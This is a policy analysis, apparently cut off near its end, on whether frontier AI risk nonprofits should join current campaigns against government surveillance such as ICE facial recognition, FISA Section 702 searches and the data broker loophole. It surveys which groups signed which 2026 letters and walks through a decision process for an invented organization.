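# Whether catastrophic-risk organizations should take up present-day anti-surveillance campaigns

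## The decision, the organizations that face it and the surveillance at issue

A frontier-risk group is a nonprofit that mainly aims to prevent large-scale disaster from the most capable AI systems. Most of the danger it works on lies in the future, but government surveillance is already happening. Immigration agents scan faces in the street, and agencies buy location records that they would otherwise need a court order to get. Campaigners against these practices look for allies, and nonprofits that work on AI are obvious candidates. The group's board decides whether to join them, and the question may well reach the board in a letter.

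On November 25, 2025, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and 24 other organizations wrote to the chief privacy officer of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about the use of facial recognition by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country. They called for ICE to stop using it in the field immediately. They also asked DHS to release any privacy analysis of the practice and to confirm whether its 2023 directive on facial recognition still applied. Under that directive, a face match may not be the sole basis for an enforcement action.

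No frontier-risk group was among the 25 signers. Suppose the organizers of the next such letter ask one to sign by Friday. Signing takes a minute, but a group that signs endorses the whole text. The 25 signers called ICE's conduct reckless and argued that it would be just as disturbing if the technology never made a mistake. A group that only wanted to see the privacy analysis could not sign for that part alone.

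A surveillance position is any public stand on a present government surveillance practice. The kind that requires the fewest resources is a sign-on, which means adding a name to a letter that somebody else wrote. The kind that requires the most is a surveillance campaign, a sustained effort, with its own staff and budget, to change a surveillance law or practice. The board must therefore decide whether to take a position at all and, if so, how many of the organization's resources to commit to it.

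### Two kinds of nonprofit

Frontier-risk groups differ a good deal in scope and approach. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, lists advanced AI, militarized AI and nuclear war among its present concerns in *Our mission*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a bipartisan advocacy group founded in late 2023 by former congressman Brad Carson and technology entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, according to its *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Encode AI sponsored California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable AI systems to disclose how they handle risk. Encode's *Our values and priorities* presents the law as a model for other states. The Alliance for Secure AI aims to educate policymakers and the public about advanced AI, according to the Washington Examiner's page on its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund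 (CAIS Action Fund) promotes policies to counter AI-related threats to national security and to maintain American leadership in AI.

The remaining three want AI development to stop or slow. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, demonstrates for an international pause on training the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent about twenty years mainly on technical research and now argues for an international halt.

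A civil liberties group is a nonprofit whose main aim is to protect rights such as privacy, speech and due process. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and EPIC are the best known in this field, and all four signed the letter to DHS. These groups measure success differently from frontier-risk groups. If ICE gave up facial recognition, that would be a success for EPIC, but a frontier-risk group would still have to explain how the change made a disaster from advanced AI less likely.

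Some organizations are borderline cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) fits the definition of a frontier-risk group only loosely, since its *AI Policy Advocacy in the Public Interest* puts tools that threaten user privacy in the same program as misaligned AI systems. Encode grew out of Encode Justice, a student network that cared about present harms from the start. On an older page, Encode reports testifying to legislatures and city councils for limits on facial recognition in public, and EFF counts Encode Justice chapters as members of its alliance of local groups. A letter about ICE is familiar work for an organization with that history, though it would be a departure for MIRI.

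### The practices

Mobile Fortify, the app that provoked the letter, lets officers identify people with a phone camera. It sends a photograph of a person's face to a matching service run by Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the officer can capture the person's fingerprints with the same camera, and the app compares them with IDENT, the largest biometric database in the US government. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarizes the internal DHS document that describes these steps. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The officer can also use a face to start what DHS calls a "Super Query". According to press reports cited by EPIC and its co-signers, this search reaches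 records on people, vehicles, addresses, phone numbers and firearms.

Under the DHS document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, people cannot decline a scan, and the photographs are kept for 15 years, including those of US citizens and those that match nothing. If an officer scans a bystander at a protest in 2026, the photograph will be on file until 2041.

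By February 2026 ICE had used the app about 100,000 times, according to a WIRED count recorded by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a DHS plan to issue the technology to local officers. More than 1,000 state and local agencies have the kind of agreement with ICE that could qualify them to receive it.

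The evidence on mistakes is weaker than the evidence on scale. The signers cited federal tests in which facial recognition erred more often on women and people of color, and the poor quality of photos taken on the street. Their one example of a citizen whom ICE wrongly judged deportable on biometric evidence comes from an April 2025 news story. The press first described Mobile Fortify two months later, so the app may not have been involved.

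Mobile Fortify is one part of immigration surveillance, the tools and databases that immigration agencies use to find, identify and track people. Much of the recent work joins records that used to be separate. According to *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, a student policy paper from the University of Michigan (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), DHS has paid the software company Palantir more than $113 million to build dashboards on individuals from sources that include the tax authority and Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Agents open the dashboards through an app that gives a person's likely address and a score for how recent and reliable the information is. People gave this information to a health program or a tax office for other purposes, and keeping the records separate had helped protect them.

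Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell to governments for breaking into phones. Encryption protects a message in transit between phones but does not help once an intruder can read the screen. Gibbons-Shapiro reports that ICE uses spyware from the company Paragon that works without the phone's owner clicking on anything. In response to a congressional letter, DHS acknowledged a "specific tool" but did not provide the requested documents on oversight.

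The two remaining practices reach far beyond immigration. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Each year a special court approves certifications that set the scope of collection, and American phone, email and cloud companies must then hand over what the agencies request. If an American writes to a targeted foreigner, those messages go into the same database. Officials can then search it for an American by name, number or email address, again without a warrant. Critics object to these searches, which they call the backdoor search loophole.

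The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) ran 3.4 million such searches in 2021, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn't Turbocharge Mass Surveillance*. In 2020 the bureau had searched for 141 identifiers of activists arrested at the George Floyd protests in Washington, though it had no reason to expect that the database held anything on them. Congress tightened the rules in 2024. An attorney must now approve a search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department must review the search within 180 days. Within months the department found that the FBI was using a filter function that got around the new rules.

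Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continued because the law lets a certification run its full year. The court approved the current certification in March (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026), and it expires on March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the authority. Members were still arguing over whether to attach it to the annual defense bill and whether to require a warrant before anyone searches the collected data for an American's communications.

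The data broker loophole lets the government buy personal data that it would need a court order to seize. It comes from a gap in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. The act forbids phone, email and remote computing companies to give customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not forbid them to pass those records to private firms, and it does not cover many of the apps that now collect location data. An app can therefore sell this data to a broker, and the broker can sell it to an agency. US Special Operations Command got access this way to Locate X, a tracking tool that drew on data from Muslim prayer and dating apps. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to make a phone company give up location records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency does not read that ruling as covering data it buys.

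### What AI changes

None of these practices needed advanced AI to begin. Section 702 dates from 2008, and face matching is a narrow task that older machine learning already did well. Advanced AI changes the cost of using what the agencies have.

Compiling a file on one person may mean searching a dozen databases, working out which of several people with the same name is the right one, and reading years of posts and purchases. Suppose this takes an analyst three hours. Files on 10,000 people then take 30,000 hours, about fifteen years of work for one employee, so an agency will reserve the effort for people it already suspects. If software does the same job in ten seconds, one machine finishes all 10,000 files in 28 hours. These figures are invented, but the proportion fits a claim that Americans for Responsible Innovation cites from research, that AI can do in seconds matching that would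 take a human investigator hours. An agency with such software no longer needs suspicion to justify the work, and can search everyone first and then look for suspects in the results.

*Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* (Scott, 2026), an analysis for EPIC, likewise argues that the number of people available to sort through purchased data used to limit how much of it could be used, and that this limit is disappearing. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly over this use of its models, wrote that AI can turn "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* points out that few laws prevent this. It may be legal both to make each purchase and to combine the data.

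Agencies are moving in this direction. ICE is building a common data and AI layer across its enforcement systems and has 12 AI applications in use (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*). DHS as a whole had identified 238 uses of AI by 2025, more than half of them at ICE and CBP (Biometric Update, *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*). 404 Media investigated Border Patrol units that analyze Americans' financial activity and pass names to local police, who then stop drivers suspected of no particular crime (discussed in Cushing, September 2026, *border patrol*, a series of posts on Techdirt).

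How well these applications work is harder to establish, because Scott and Americans for Responsible Innovation were both arguing for surveillance bills before Congress, and a list of applications in use does not measure their effect. Older systems are also hard to combine. DHS wants a single search engine for faces, fingerprints and iris scans, but WIRED found that it would probably have to convert old records to a common format or write software to translate between them. The cost of surveillance will still fall, but it will fall first where the data are already well organized.

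Frontier-risk groups have their own reason to care about surveillance. Anyone who means to seize power, or to hold on to it unlawfully, has to know who is organizing against them. In the past that took a large staff of informants, clerks and police, and the plan could fail if enough of them refused to go along. If software does the clerks' work, clerks can no longer obstruct the plan by refusing. Some frontier-risk groups already count concentration of power among the disasters they exist to prevent. The Future of Life Institute opposes AI that poses large-scale risks "including via power concentration", and Encode's short list of priorities includes both extreme power concentration and AI-enabled catastrophe. Neither statement mentions immigration agents or Section 702, and a face scan on a sidewalk is far from a permanent autocracy. The argument is strongest against the bulk searching and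 combining of citizens' records. It is much weaker as support for complaints about error rates, because wrongful arrests do great harm to the people arrested but have little effect on the balance of power.

### The example group and the steps of the decision

Consider an invented organization, the example group. It is a frontier-risk group with 20 staff, $4 million of yearly spending and supporters in both parties. In US tax law it is a 501(c)(3), which means that donors can deduct their gifts and that it may lobby only within limits. (The CAIS Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely but cannot offer its donors the deduction.)

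Each employee costs the example group $200,000 a year with overheads, or about $100 for each of 2,000 working hours. If two people spend five hours each on reading the letter against ICE, checking its claims and clearing it with the director, the signature costs $1,000, one four-thousandth of the yearly budget. A board that looked only at the money would sign nearly everything. The costs that ought to worry it are of other kinds, and so are the benefits. It can take them in this order:

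1. Find out which frontier-risk groups have already taken surveillance positions, and which have kept out.
2. Ask what the group stands to gain in allies, and in credibility with people who suspect that it cares only about hypothetical dangers.
3. Estimate the counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if the group acts and what would have happened anyway. A twenty-sixth signature may change nothing.
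4. Weigh the partisan exposure: the risk that one party's politicians or voters come to see the group as an opponent. Frontier AI rules, the laws on testing, security, reporting or development that most of these groups want, need votes, often from both parties.
5. Compare the position with the group's own monitoring proposals. Many safety plans require somebody to watch chips, computing use, model users or developers, and a group that denounces all monitoring will have trouble defending them.
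6. Read the tax law and the grant agreements.
7. Consider what a wider agenda would do to the organization. Issue expansion is a deliberate decision to work on a further issue; mission drift is a gradual shift of staff, money and identity away from the stated aim, which nobody decided on.
8. Choose a form, from a sign-on to a full campaign.

The form of involvement comes last because the earlier answers may rule out one form but not another. For example, a group that should not run an anti-surveillance campaign may still have good reason to sign a letter.

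## Which frontier-risk groups have taken surveillance positions, and which have not

Four frontier-risk groups took surveillance positions in the first half of 2026: the Alliance for Secure AI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Their positions concerned the Pentagon's use of AI, or the government's warrantless access to Americans' messages and purchased data. None of these groups had signed any of four documents against immigration surveillance that civil liberties groups and their allies in Congress issued the winter before. The CAIS Action Fund, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) signed none of those documents, and none of the ones in which the other frontier-risk groups took their positions.

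Most of these positions grew out of a single event, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms, which partly explains why some groups have taken one and others have not.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms ruled out several uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two because it did not believe Claude was safe for either purpose.

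The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* describes what followed. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide the model without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

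Much depended on the word "lawful", because the data broker loophole meant that a promise to obey the law would still allow software that profiles most of the population. Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow analysis of "commercial bulk data on Americans", including their movements and browsing.

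Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the courts have disagreed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for the company outright on August 27. She found that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, as well as the law on how agencies make decisions. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim" in the introduction. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. It held that balancing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility.

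Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also still pending in the fall. For now, one court has upheld the blacklisting under one law, and another has struck it down under a different law.

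The two courts ruled on procurement and on retaliation for speech, not on what the government may do with AI and Americans' data. Anthropic concedes in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. A final victory would protect Anthropic's right to refuse, but the Pentagon could still find another supplier. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard for classified systems before Anthropic's deadline ran out. Anyone who objected to the surveillance itself, and not only to the treatment of Anthropic, had to go to Congress.

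### Who filed court briefs

Many people and organizations outside the lawsuit offered the judges arguments in amicus briefs, nearly all of them for Anthropic. In the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU and CDT filed a brief together, and EFF joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Cato Institute and others in another. Former service secretaries, national security officials, 149 former judges, investors, technology trade associations, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google also supported the company. The government had the support of one brief, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, the institute's chief legal affairs officer accused Anthropic of wanting the standing of a national asset without the obligations.

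None of the frontier-risk groups named above filed or joined a brief in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* before the end of August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket. The closest to such groups among those that did were Fathom and the Institute for Progress, which work on AI policy among other things. They joined a brief with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank.

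The early briefs in California came from similar groups. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) covers those filed by March 23 and lists Microsoft and a union of federal employees among the supporters, but no frontier-risk group. Four digital and civil rights organizations, including Access Now and the Center for Constitutional Rights, backed neither side and accused Anthropic and the Pentagon of committing war crimes together. The Clearinghouse describes those who filed more briefs in June only as former officials, public interest organizations and private companies, so a frontier-risk group could be among them.

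The work involved explains some of this. The ACLU and CDT submitted almost 6,500 words one week after Anthropic sued, and a group without litigators could hardly have matched that. But joining an existing brief takes much less work, and three people added their names to the Foundation for American Innovation's brief between March and April. Some frontier-risk groups may also have been reluctant to defend an AI company in court. ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI want companies like Anthropic to stop or slow their main work.

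The judges still heard the safety argument from others. Nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, told the California court that the best current AI systems cannot reliably handle lethal targeting and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. In a press release on its brief with CDT, the ACLU said that AI can do damage when agencies apply it to huge stores of personal data, and that loopholes in privacy law let them do so. A frontier-risk group that also filed would have needed to add something to these two filings.

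### The positions of February to June 2026

The Alliance for Secure AI acted first, writing to the leaders of five congressional committees on February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline. Its co-signers were Common Cause, which works on voting and government accountability, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian youth organization. In their letter (Common Cause, 2026), they asked the committees to summon Hegseth to testify, obtain the Pentagon's correspondence with four AI companies, and require regular reports on the AI in its classified systems. They argued that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies regardless of the technology used, and that Congress should settle any gap in the law instead of leaving it to a contract negotiation. The three requests are modest, since none would have ended a surveillance practice and a group could make all of them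 without having decided which practices should end.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) appeared a day later. Tegmark, who founded and chairs the institute, called on lawmakers to write both of Anthropic's red lines into law, arguing that basic rights should not depend on a company's internal policy. He gave three arguments against autonomous weapons: current AI is unpredictable, such weapons could escalate a conflict by accident, and they would spread easily to adversaries and non-state groups. He gave surveillance much less attention, calling it an affront to "dignity and liberty" and a line that nobody should cross. FLI continued its weapons work, and in September it cosponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations.

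Commenting so quickly was risky. Tegmark praised OpenAI along with Anthropic for standing up for the red lines. Three weeks later, FLI signed a letter warning that one of the largest AI companies appeared to have agreed to any use the government deems lawful, with a link to a news story about OpenAI.

ARI's first position came through its president, Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army. On March 5 he and 34 others wrote to the leaders of the two armed services committees. *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) gives the text and lists the signers. Three signers noted that they were acting as individuals. Carson did not, so his signature can fairly be counted as ARI's. The letter asked Congress to set rules for AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and to look into the treatment of Anthropic. Much of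 its case rested on business confidence, free speech and national security, including the claim that the country is in "an AI race it cannot afford to lose". A group that wants the race to stop could hardly have signed a letter containing that claim, whatever its view of surveillance.

Section 702 was due to expire in April. In a March 19 letter organized by Demand Progress and the Project On Government Oversight, 133 organizations asked Congress not to renew it without closing the data broker loophole. This demand bore directly on the Pentagon dispute, because an agency that needed a court order to buy the data would have far less to feed into an AI system, whichever company supplied the model. The Alliance for Secure AI, Encode and FLI signed. ARI, the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, ControlAI, PauseAI and MIRI are not on the list of signatories.

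A signer has little say over how the organizers present a letter. The headline of Demand Progress' press release, *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose* (2026), presented the groups as opposing renewal, but the letter itself left room for renewal with the loophole closed. The release's opening paragraph named eight of the 133 signers, including FLI and two progressive campaign organizations, Indivisible and MoveOn.

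On June 18, after Section 702 had lapsed, ARI joined a smaller coalition in writing to the leaders of the House judiciary and intelligence committees. The copy from the Consumer Federation of America (2026) lists 14 signers, and ARI is the only frontier-risk group among them. ARI's announcement, *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, by Rocco, lists one more, the National Hispanic Media Coalition. These groups went further than the 133 had in March. They wanted Congress to close the data broker loophole and also to require a warrant before any official reads an American's communications in the Section 702 database.

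The reasons in these five documents are mostly those a civil liberties group would give: the Constitution, privacy, free speech and the proper role of Congress. ARI and its partners came closest to the argument about concentrated power when they warned that AI would make privacy violations harder to detect and "far more dangerous to democracy". Nobody claimed that limits on surveillance would lower the chance of a disaster from advanced AI. A board can cite FLI or ARI as a respectable peer that has acted, but it will have to explain for itself how acting serves its mission.

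### The immigration documents

No frontier-risk group signed EPIC's letter against Mobile Fortify or the next immigration letter, which Fight for the Future (2026) and 42 other groups sent to Congress on January 20. The groups asked lawmakers to block any Homeland Security funding bill that included money for ICE or, failing that, to stop the agency from buying and using surveillance technology. Many of the signers were local organizations, such as Indivisible chapters in Washington State.

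On February 5 four Democrats introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which would ban ICE and CBP from using facial recognition and other biometric identification and require deletion of the data already collected. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Representative Pramila Jayapal, 2026) lists eight endorsers, including the ACLU, EFF and EPIC, but no frontier-risk group.

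A week later the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 national organizations, wrote to the Senate homeland security committee with 26 co-signers, again without a frontier-risk group. Its *Civil Rights Letter to Senate Homeland Security and Government Affairs Committee* (2026) calls for independent audits, public findings, penalties for noncompliance and an oversight body with power to investigate, all of which would be familiar to people who work on frontier AI rules. But its first demand is no additional funding for ICE or CBP, so a group that signed to support the audits would also have been taking a side in the budget fight over immigration enforcement.

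| Date | Document | Main request | Signers | Frontier-risk signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 25, 2025 | Mobile Fortify letter, EPIC | Stop ICE's facial recognition in the field | 25 groups | None |
| Jan 20, 2026 | ICE funding letter, Fight for the Future | Block ICE funding, or halt its surveillance technology | 43 groups | None |
| Feb 5, 2026 | Bill announcement, Office of Representative Pramila Jayapal | Ban biometric identification at ICE and CBP | 8 endorsers | None |
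| Feb 12, 2026 | Letter on DHS surveillance, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | No new money for ICE or CBP; limits and audits | 27 groups | None |
| Feb 26, 2026 | Pentagon oversight letter, Common Cause | Testimony, documents and regular reports | 3 groups | Alliance for Secure AI |
| Feb 27, 2026 | Tegmark's statement, Future of Life Institute | Put both red lines into law | 1 group | FLI |
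| Mar 5, 2026 | Letter on Anthropic, Foundation for American Innovation | Rules for military AI; review of the designation | 35 people | ARI, through its president |
| Mar 19, 2026 | Section 702 letter, Demand Progress | No renewal unless the data broker loophole closes | 133 groups | Alliance for Secure AI, Encode, FLI |
| Jun 18, 2026 | Section 702 letter, Consumer Federation of America | Warrant requirement; close the data broker loophole | 14 groups | ARI |

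### Why a name may be missing

A frontier-risk group may be missing from a list of signers because it declined, was never asked, missed the deadline or disliked a single sentence. The table therefore doesn't show that groups that supported Section 702 reform rejected the immigration campaigns.

A group's absence from a letter does not show that it opposes the letter's demands. ARI did not sign the March letter on Section 702, but in June it signed a letter that made the same demand and a stronger one. FLI, Encode and the Alliance signed in March but not in June, and all three probably did not change their minds about data brokers. Even EFF, which has opposed warrantless surveillance for decades, is not among the 133 signatories. None of the four best-known civil liberties groups (the ACLU, EFF, EPIC and CDT) signed the January letter on ICE funding, but three of them endorsed a ban on ICE's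 facial recognition sixteen days later.

Some frontier-risk groups were probably never invited to sign the Mobile Fortify letter. The groups behind it introduced themselves as organizations "dedicated to preserving privacy, civil liberties, and civil rights", which does not describe MIRI or ControlAI. The March campaign was about AI, which gave its organizers a reason to invite a wider range of groups, and the press release put "AI" first in its description of the signers. The two campaigns drew on the same circle of organizations, as fourteen of the 25 that signed against Mobile Fortify also signed on March 19. Someone in that circle had evidently reached three frontier-risk groups by then, but it is unknown whether anyone had thought to contact them in November.

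The dates are a more serious difficulty. All four immigration documents came out before February 26, and frontier-risk groups took all their positions on or after that day. Two explanations fit this equally well. These groups may avoid immigration issues, because of the politics or because the subject seems remote from their mission. Or they may have paid little attention to any kind of surveillance until the Pentagon tried to force an AI company to allow it. Encode is an exception, since it worked on facial recognition in its early years. Immigration letters from after March 2026 would help distinguish the two explanations. If organizers invited FLI or the Alliance to sign one and they declined, that would be evidence that they avoid the issue.

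The kind of group also seems to matter. Of the four that took positions, ARI and Encode are borderline frontier-risk groups, and FLI already opposes concentration of power. The groups missing from every list of signers include the three that want to stop or slow AI development, which have narrower agendas. This is only a plausible reading, since it rests on eight groups. ControlAI or PauseAI may also have commented on the Pentagon dispute in a newsletter or a speech, which a list of signers would not show.

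A board can find out by phone. Half-hour calls to each of the eight would cost the example group a total of $400 in staff time. The caller can ask whether the group received an invitation, what it decided and what it was worried about. People will often explain a refusal over the phone when they would never do so in print.

### Europe and Britain

The American pattern may not hold in Europe, where the European Union's AI Act dealt with both biometric surveillance and the most capable AI models. Digital rights groups, many of them in a coalition called Reclaim Your Face, campaigned for a ban on biometric identification in public places. The final text limits police use of real-time identification to a list of purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack. The act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which is the part closest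 to frontier-risk groups' aims. An organization lobbying on those duties dealt with many of the same officials and legislators as the campaigners against face recognition.

FLI has staff in Europe and was active throughout those negotiations. It is unclear whether it signed on to the biometric campaign, or what part, if any, ControlAI and PauseAI played. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and much of the public campaigning on biometrics took place over the next two years. ControlAI and PauseAI were both founded in 2023, too late to sign the early letters, so their absence from those lists would not indicate their position on surveillance.

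In Britain, Big Brother Watch and Liberty have campaigned against police use of live facial recognition since the late 2010s, under governments of both main parties. These campaigns are therefore a better test than the American immigration letters of whether frontier-risk groups avoid the issue of facial recognition itself or avoid a fight with one administration. A board in London or Brussels that receives a request to join such a campaign should check who signed the local open letters, and when, before assuming its peers have stayed out.

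## What a group can gain in credibility and allies

A board member who wants to sign the next surveillance letter will probably say that it would win the group friends. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Civil liberties groups distrust frontier-risk groups for ignoring the harm that AI does now.
2. A public position on a present harm reduces that distrust.
3. The new allies then support frontier AI rules.
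4. Their support makes those rules more likely to pass.

The argument depends on all four premises being true. If a board gives each premise a 70 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). There is good evidence for the distrust and fair evidence on lobbying coalitions, but much less for the two premises between them.

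### What the critics object to

Writers on AI ethics, which studies AI's present effects on people, have voiced this distrust openly. Brian Chen, policy director of the technology research institute Data & Society, did so in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023). Chen contrasted a well-funded "existential risk" camp, which fears that AI could exterminate humanity, with advocates who work on harms to workers, the climate and civil rights. Politicians wanted to unite the two under the name of AI safety, and Chen urged the advocates to "resist the broad political banner". Chen expected the likely result to be a bureaucracy of standards and reports that would not curb the mass collection of personal data. Chen drew a parallel with American policing, where the Truman administration promised to protect Black Americans from "lawless" violence by white mobs, but the goal shifted from ending violence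 to modernizing the police bureaucracy.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who sowed doubt about known dangers, whereas the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that speculative fears of extinction were helping to justify a rushed rollout of military AI. The complaint closest to the premise is in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which argues that governments convene task forces on hypothetical systems while "constraints on algorithmic surveillance" still depend on inadequate laws.

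Only the last of these criticisms is about neglect. A frontier-risk group could answer the Noema essay by signing every surveillance letter for a year, but Kayser-Bril could still think that the group's warnings help the industry, and Chen could still think that its remedies are too weak.

The hostility also has limits. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from the European digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, accepts long-term risks as serious and objects only to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives. Kayser-Bril heads AlgorithmWatch's journalism team, so both views exist within one organization.

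Organizations accused of distracting people from AI's immediate harms can cite Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Reading about catastrophic risks made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophic items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

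This is a good answer about public opinion, but the complaint in the Noema essay is about where governments direct money and rules, which a survey of newspaper readers cannot settle. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that resources have not moved away from present harms either, though it comes from the AI safety side of the dispute.

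The groups most likely to send the letter may not share this distrust. Chen and Kayser-Bril work for a research institute and a watchdog, not for the ACLU, CDT, EFF or EPIC, whose lawyers may have no strong opinion about frontier-risk groups. If so, the obstacle is unfamiliarity, and a few shared meetings might remove it more easily than a public position would.

### Whether a surveillance position reduces the distrust

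The AI Now Institute and Data & Society both signed the March letter on Section 702 that Demand Progress helped organize, as did three frontier-risk groups. Their distrust of those groups evidently didn't stop them from signing the same letter. But the letter had 133 signatories, so signing it didn't mean vouching for the others.

The letter did not end the quarrel either. In November 2026, eight months after the letter, WIRED asked ten experts what people should really fear from AI. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". This is unsurprising, since Khlaaf doubts the evidence for extinction risk, and agreeing about data brokers has no bearing on that evidence.

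Taking a position on surveillance can even increase the distrust if it looks opportunistic. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction from AI, told the magazine Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". An EPIC lawyer who reads that may reasonably wonder how long such an ally will keep working on surveillance. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also quotes the researcher Richard Ngo, who warned that outsiders find it "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when those motivations tend to lead to the same results as deliberately pursuing power.

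A group best protects its credibility by giving its real reason for joining a campaign. A frontier-risk group can say that it opposes bulk searches of citizens' records because they would help someone seize power, and that it has no special expertise on wrongful arrests. Allies then know which letters to expect it to sign. A signature that takes $1,000 of staff time is weak evidence of sincerity, because an insincere group could afford it as easily as a sincere one. Encode's work against facial recognition is more convincing because Encode did it years before the Pentagon dispute put the subject in the news.

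The four frontier-risk groups that took surveillance positions in 2026 all did so after the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic, so a reader of Kayser-Bril could conclude that they were trying to help an AI company. The Future of Life Institute made that conclusion easier to draw by praising Anthropic and OpenAI in its statement, as did ARI's president by signing the March 5 letter, which asked Congress to review Anthropic's treatment. The Section 702 letter is much less open to this suspicion. Its signers asked for a change in the law that would bind the government whichever company supplied the software. They did not name Anthropic, and they treated another large AI company's agreement with the Pentagon as part of the problem. A group can protect itself in the same way by supporting a rule without mentioning the company involved.

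### The September letter on frontier AI

On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and several individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the Senate, which was working on a national framework for AI. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they made three main requests. The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI. Companies should be required to let independent evaluators test their advanced models. Federal law should set minimum requirements that states may add to.

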